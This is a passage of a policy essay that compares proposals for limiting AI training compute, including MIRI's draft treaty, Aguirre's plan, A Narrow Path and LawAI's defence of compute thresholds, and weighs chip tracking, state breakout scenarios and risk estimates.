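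A reader in the discussion on Astral Codex Ten argued that computers differ from nuclear plants in an important way, because uranium enrichment is an industrial process unrelated to consumer goods, whereas AI chips are optimised versions of things that billions of people own. Another reader expected manufacturers to design chips that fell just below any legal limit, developers to train on them, and regulators to respond by covering more and more hardware. Others replied that the law often draws somewhat arbitrary lines, and that AI chips already differ enough from gaming cards for regulators to tell them apart.

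MIRI's limit would be less vulnerable to this trick because it applies to total computing capacity, so slightly slower chips would still count. But the worry about expanding rules is reasonable, because by MIRI's own reasoning the limit has to fall as training becomes more efficient, and each reduction would extend the rules to smaller owners.

Aguirre claims that a limit on computation would not require "privacy-shattering surveillance", since only a handful of large companies would have to cooperate. Inspectors could receive technical measurements without seeing any data or models, and the monitoring software could be open for anyone to examine. This argument fits his proposal, which begins to regulate at the speed of about 1,000 H100s, but not MIRI's limit of 16, which would affect university laboratories and small companies. Aguirre also concedes that national control of this kind would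 look much like nationalising computation, though he thinks that would be safer than a government taking over the most powerful AI software.

Better hardware might reduce the conflict between verification and privacy. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes chips that enforce agreed rules themselves, including a limit on the total operations in a training run. Several countries would set the rules together, and the system would be open source so others could check that it enforced nothing else. Such chips could also confirm facts about training data without revealing the data. But they would have to resist tampering even by governments. Some readers of Astral Codex Ten also objected more strongly to locks on their own computers than to registration.

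Scher and colleagues answer the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that companies' current course could also lead to it. On that course, they say, a private company will probably build superintelligence, and between one and ten people could end up controlling it. Those people could gain unrivalled economic and military power and make their rule permanent.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because it applies only if the builders can control superintelligence, which MIRI considers unlikely with present methods. It should also do little to persuade people who doubt that superintelligence is near, since they will compare the new powers with life today and see a real loss.

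### What happens when a country breaks out?

MIRI wants to concentrate chips in declared data centres partly so that governments can shut them down. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown a reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the electricity to a whole facility from a single point.

It works well against a company. But if a government breaks the agreement, its police and soldiers control the building and can send the inspectors home. Other countries could then disable the chips remotely, if the chips had a secure mechanism for this, or impose sanctions, sabotage the facility by cyberattack, or destroy it.

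Known locations would make all of this easier. Scher and colleagues hope that a government will have less reason to try if it expects to lose its data centres. But MIRI also warns that other members may abandon the agreement and join the race if they have their own computing hardware and doubt that they can stop the project.

Tracking gives other countries an earlier warning and a list of targets, but it doesn't slow down the country that breaks out, which would still have its chips. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, in about 12 days. A government that seized a declared data centre of that size could complete a training run that large before other countries had agreed on sanctions.

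Leaving chips in place is therefore also dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if governments dismantled all existing AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They chose to leave the chips in use because people would keep the benefits of existing AI and governments would be more likely to agree. Their proposed limit on yearly production would keep stocks from growing too quickly but do little about existing stocks.

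The nuclear precedent is also less encouraging than MIRI suggests. MIRI would like an AI agreement to have at least as many members as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. Scher and colleagues credit that treaty with reducing the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. Although the world has survived those four exceptions, MIRI believes it would not survive one superintelligence, so an AI agreement that worked only as well as the nuclear treaty would fail.

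### What does a mistake cost?

MIRI argues for a very low limit on the grounds that a few hampered projects matter far less than everyone's life. Hampered projects may be the only harm from limiting how many chips individuals can keep unmonitored, but the agreement as a whole would also stop the training of better general-purpose models everywhere, possibly for decades. In discussing the training limits, MIRI writes that a threshold set too low "would leave a huge amount of value on the table". Scher and colleagues list further drawbacks, including losses for industry and financial markets and the risk that inspections leak sensitive information.

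The case for a halt depends heavily on the size of the risk. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and they argue that even this would justify a halt. But the estimates they cite do not all measure the same thing. Dario Amodei's 10 to 25% is the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation, which need not mean extinction. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 38% of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, while most put it lower, assuming that AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks.

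A low figure does not by itself refute the argument. Suppose the total risk of extinction is 10%, and lowering the limit on unmonitored chips from 100 to 16 removes a thousandth of that risk. The chance of extinction then falls by one in 10,000, which is equivalent to saving 800,000 of the eight billion people alive, on average. That would justify a lot of inconvenience. If the total risk is one in a million, the same change saves eight lives on average, and the cost of finding and inspecting thousands of small clusters looks much too high. The figure of a thousandth is invented for this example, and nobody knows the real share.

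The example also shows why the argument cannot justify a particular limit. Lowering the limit from 16 chips to one would presumably remove a little more risk, so the same reasoning would support that too. MIRI stops at 16 because smaller clusters are harder to find and because it wants to leave hobbyists alone. These are sensible practical reasons, but they mean that MIRI, like its critics, weighs the drawbacks of a strict limit against its benefits.

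Some of the harms may also be hard to reverse. If governments used the new powers to entrench themselves, people could not easily repeal the agreement after deciding that the limit was too low.

### How other proposals combine the two limits

Other advocates of a ban agree that enforcement requires some control of hardware, but few would go as far as MIRI. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a register of where chips are, while only MIRI's would require owners to consolidate their chips in monitored facilities.

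Aguirre's ban starts at a total of 10²⁷ operations. Nobody had used that many to train an AI system when he wrote, so the ban would not have stopped anyone at first. MIRI's ban starts at 10²⁴, a thousand times lower.

His total also includes the computation a model uses to produce an answer and all the computation behind its training data, according to an appendix to Keep the Future Human. If another AI model produced some of that data, the computation behind that model counts too, unless a person has changed the material significantly. The total for a small model that learned from a large one would therefore include the large one's total, which EU law leaves out.

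To enforce his limits on total computation and computing speed, Aguirre would build controls into the chips without limiting how many anyone can own. Timing a chip's reply to a signal would show roughly how far away it could be. Because nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres. Chips could also be built to connect only to chips on an approved list, or to stop after a certain number of operations until the owner obtains a new permit. Aguirre would also impose strict legal liability on companies whose systems are highly capable, general and autonomous.

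*A Narrow Path* is stricter about hardware than MIRI's draft in one respect. On Koopmanschap and Barten's reading, it limits computing speed to the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, whereas MIRI's draft sets no speed limit for declared facilities. *A Narrow Path* would also include on-site inspectors and a means of shutting chips down. Aguirre describes the plan as channelling all frontier AI development through one international body. He would support it as well as his own plan, but thinks it would take even more political will.

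All three proposals ban training above some total amount of computation and use hardware to enforce the ban. The large differences in their figures come mostly from disagreement about how much computation is dangerous.

### The case for thresholds alone

Defenders of training thresholds can accept that AI may become dangerous and still think the law should respond in proportion to the evidence.

LawAI's *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* defends compute thresholds to the experts whom Governor Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047. LawAI, a legal research group, argues that governments have to draw lines even though most characteristics they regulate vary by degree. It grants that no model suddenly changes in kind when its training compute passes a particular number. But a threshold lets governments place duties on a few developers and leave everybody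 else alone. This matters because advanced AI may also do a lot of good in areas such as health care and drug discovery, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* stresses.

Another advantage of thresholds is that the EU and California already enforce laws based on them, while Scher and colleagues admit that there is not yet the political will for their agreement. These laws are modest, but because they apply to today's leading developers, they may reduce risk more than an ambitious treaty that no government signs.

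Finally, lawmakers can change thresholds as they learn more. LawAI expects this to be necessary because better algorithms and hardware can make a fixed number obsolete. Officials could use incident reports and safety evaluations to decide whether to tighten or loosen the rules. If the evidence became alarming, a legislature could replace a reporting requirement with a permit requirement or a ban.

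Amending the law as problems appear is a good way to handle most technologies, and it is the better policy for AI if dangerous capabilities develop gradually and produce smaller accidents first. MIRI objects that the first serious failure of a superintelligence might leave nobody to amend the law. Slow amendment is a problem even if failures are far less severe. The European Commission has still not changed its training-compute threshold, and California would need a new statute to change its own.

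A threshold law also does little to prepare for a ban. A government that decided to stop large training runs would first have to find out who owned the chips and where they were. A duty to report large clusters, like the one in the 2023 US executive order, would provide much of this information without limiting what anyone may own. Scher and colleagues themselves would introduce their agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and measures to build confidence between countries.
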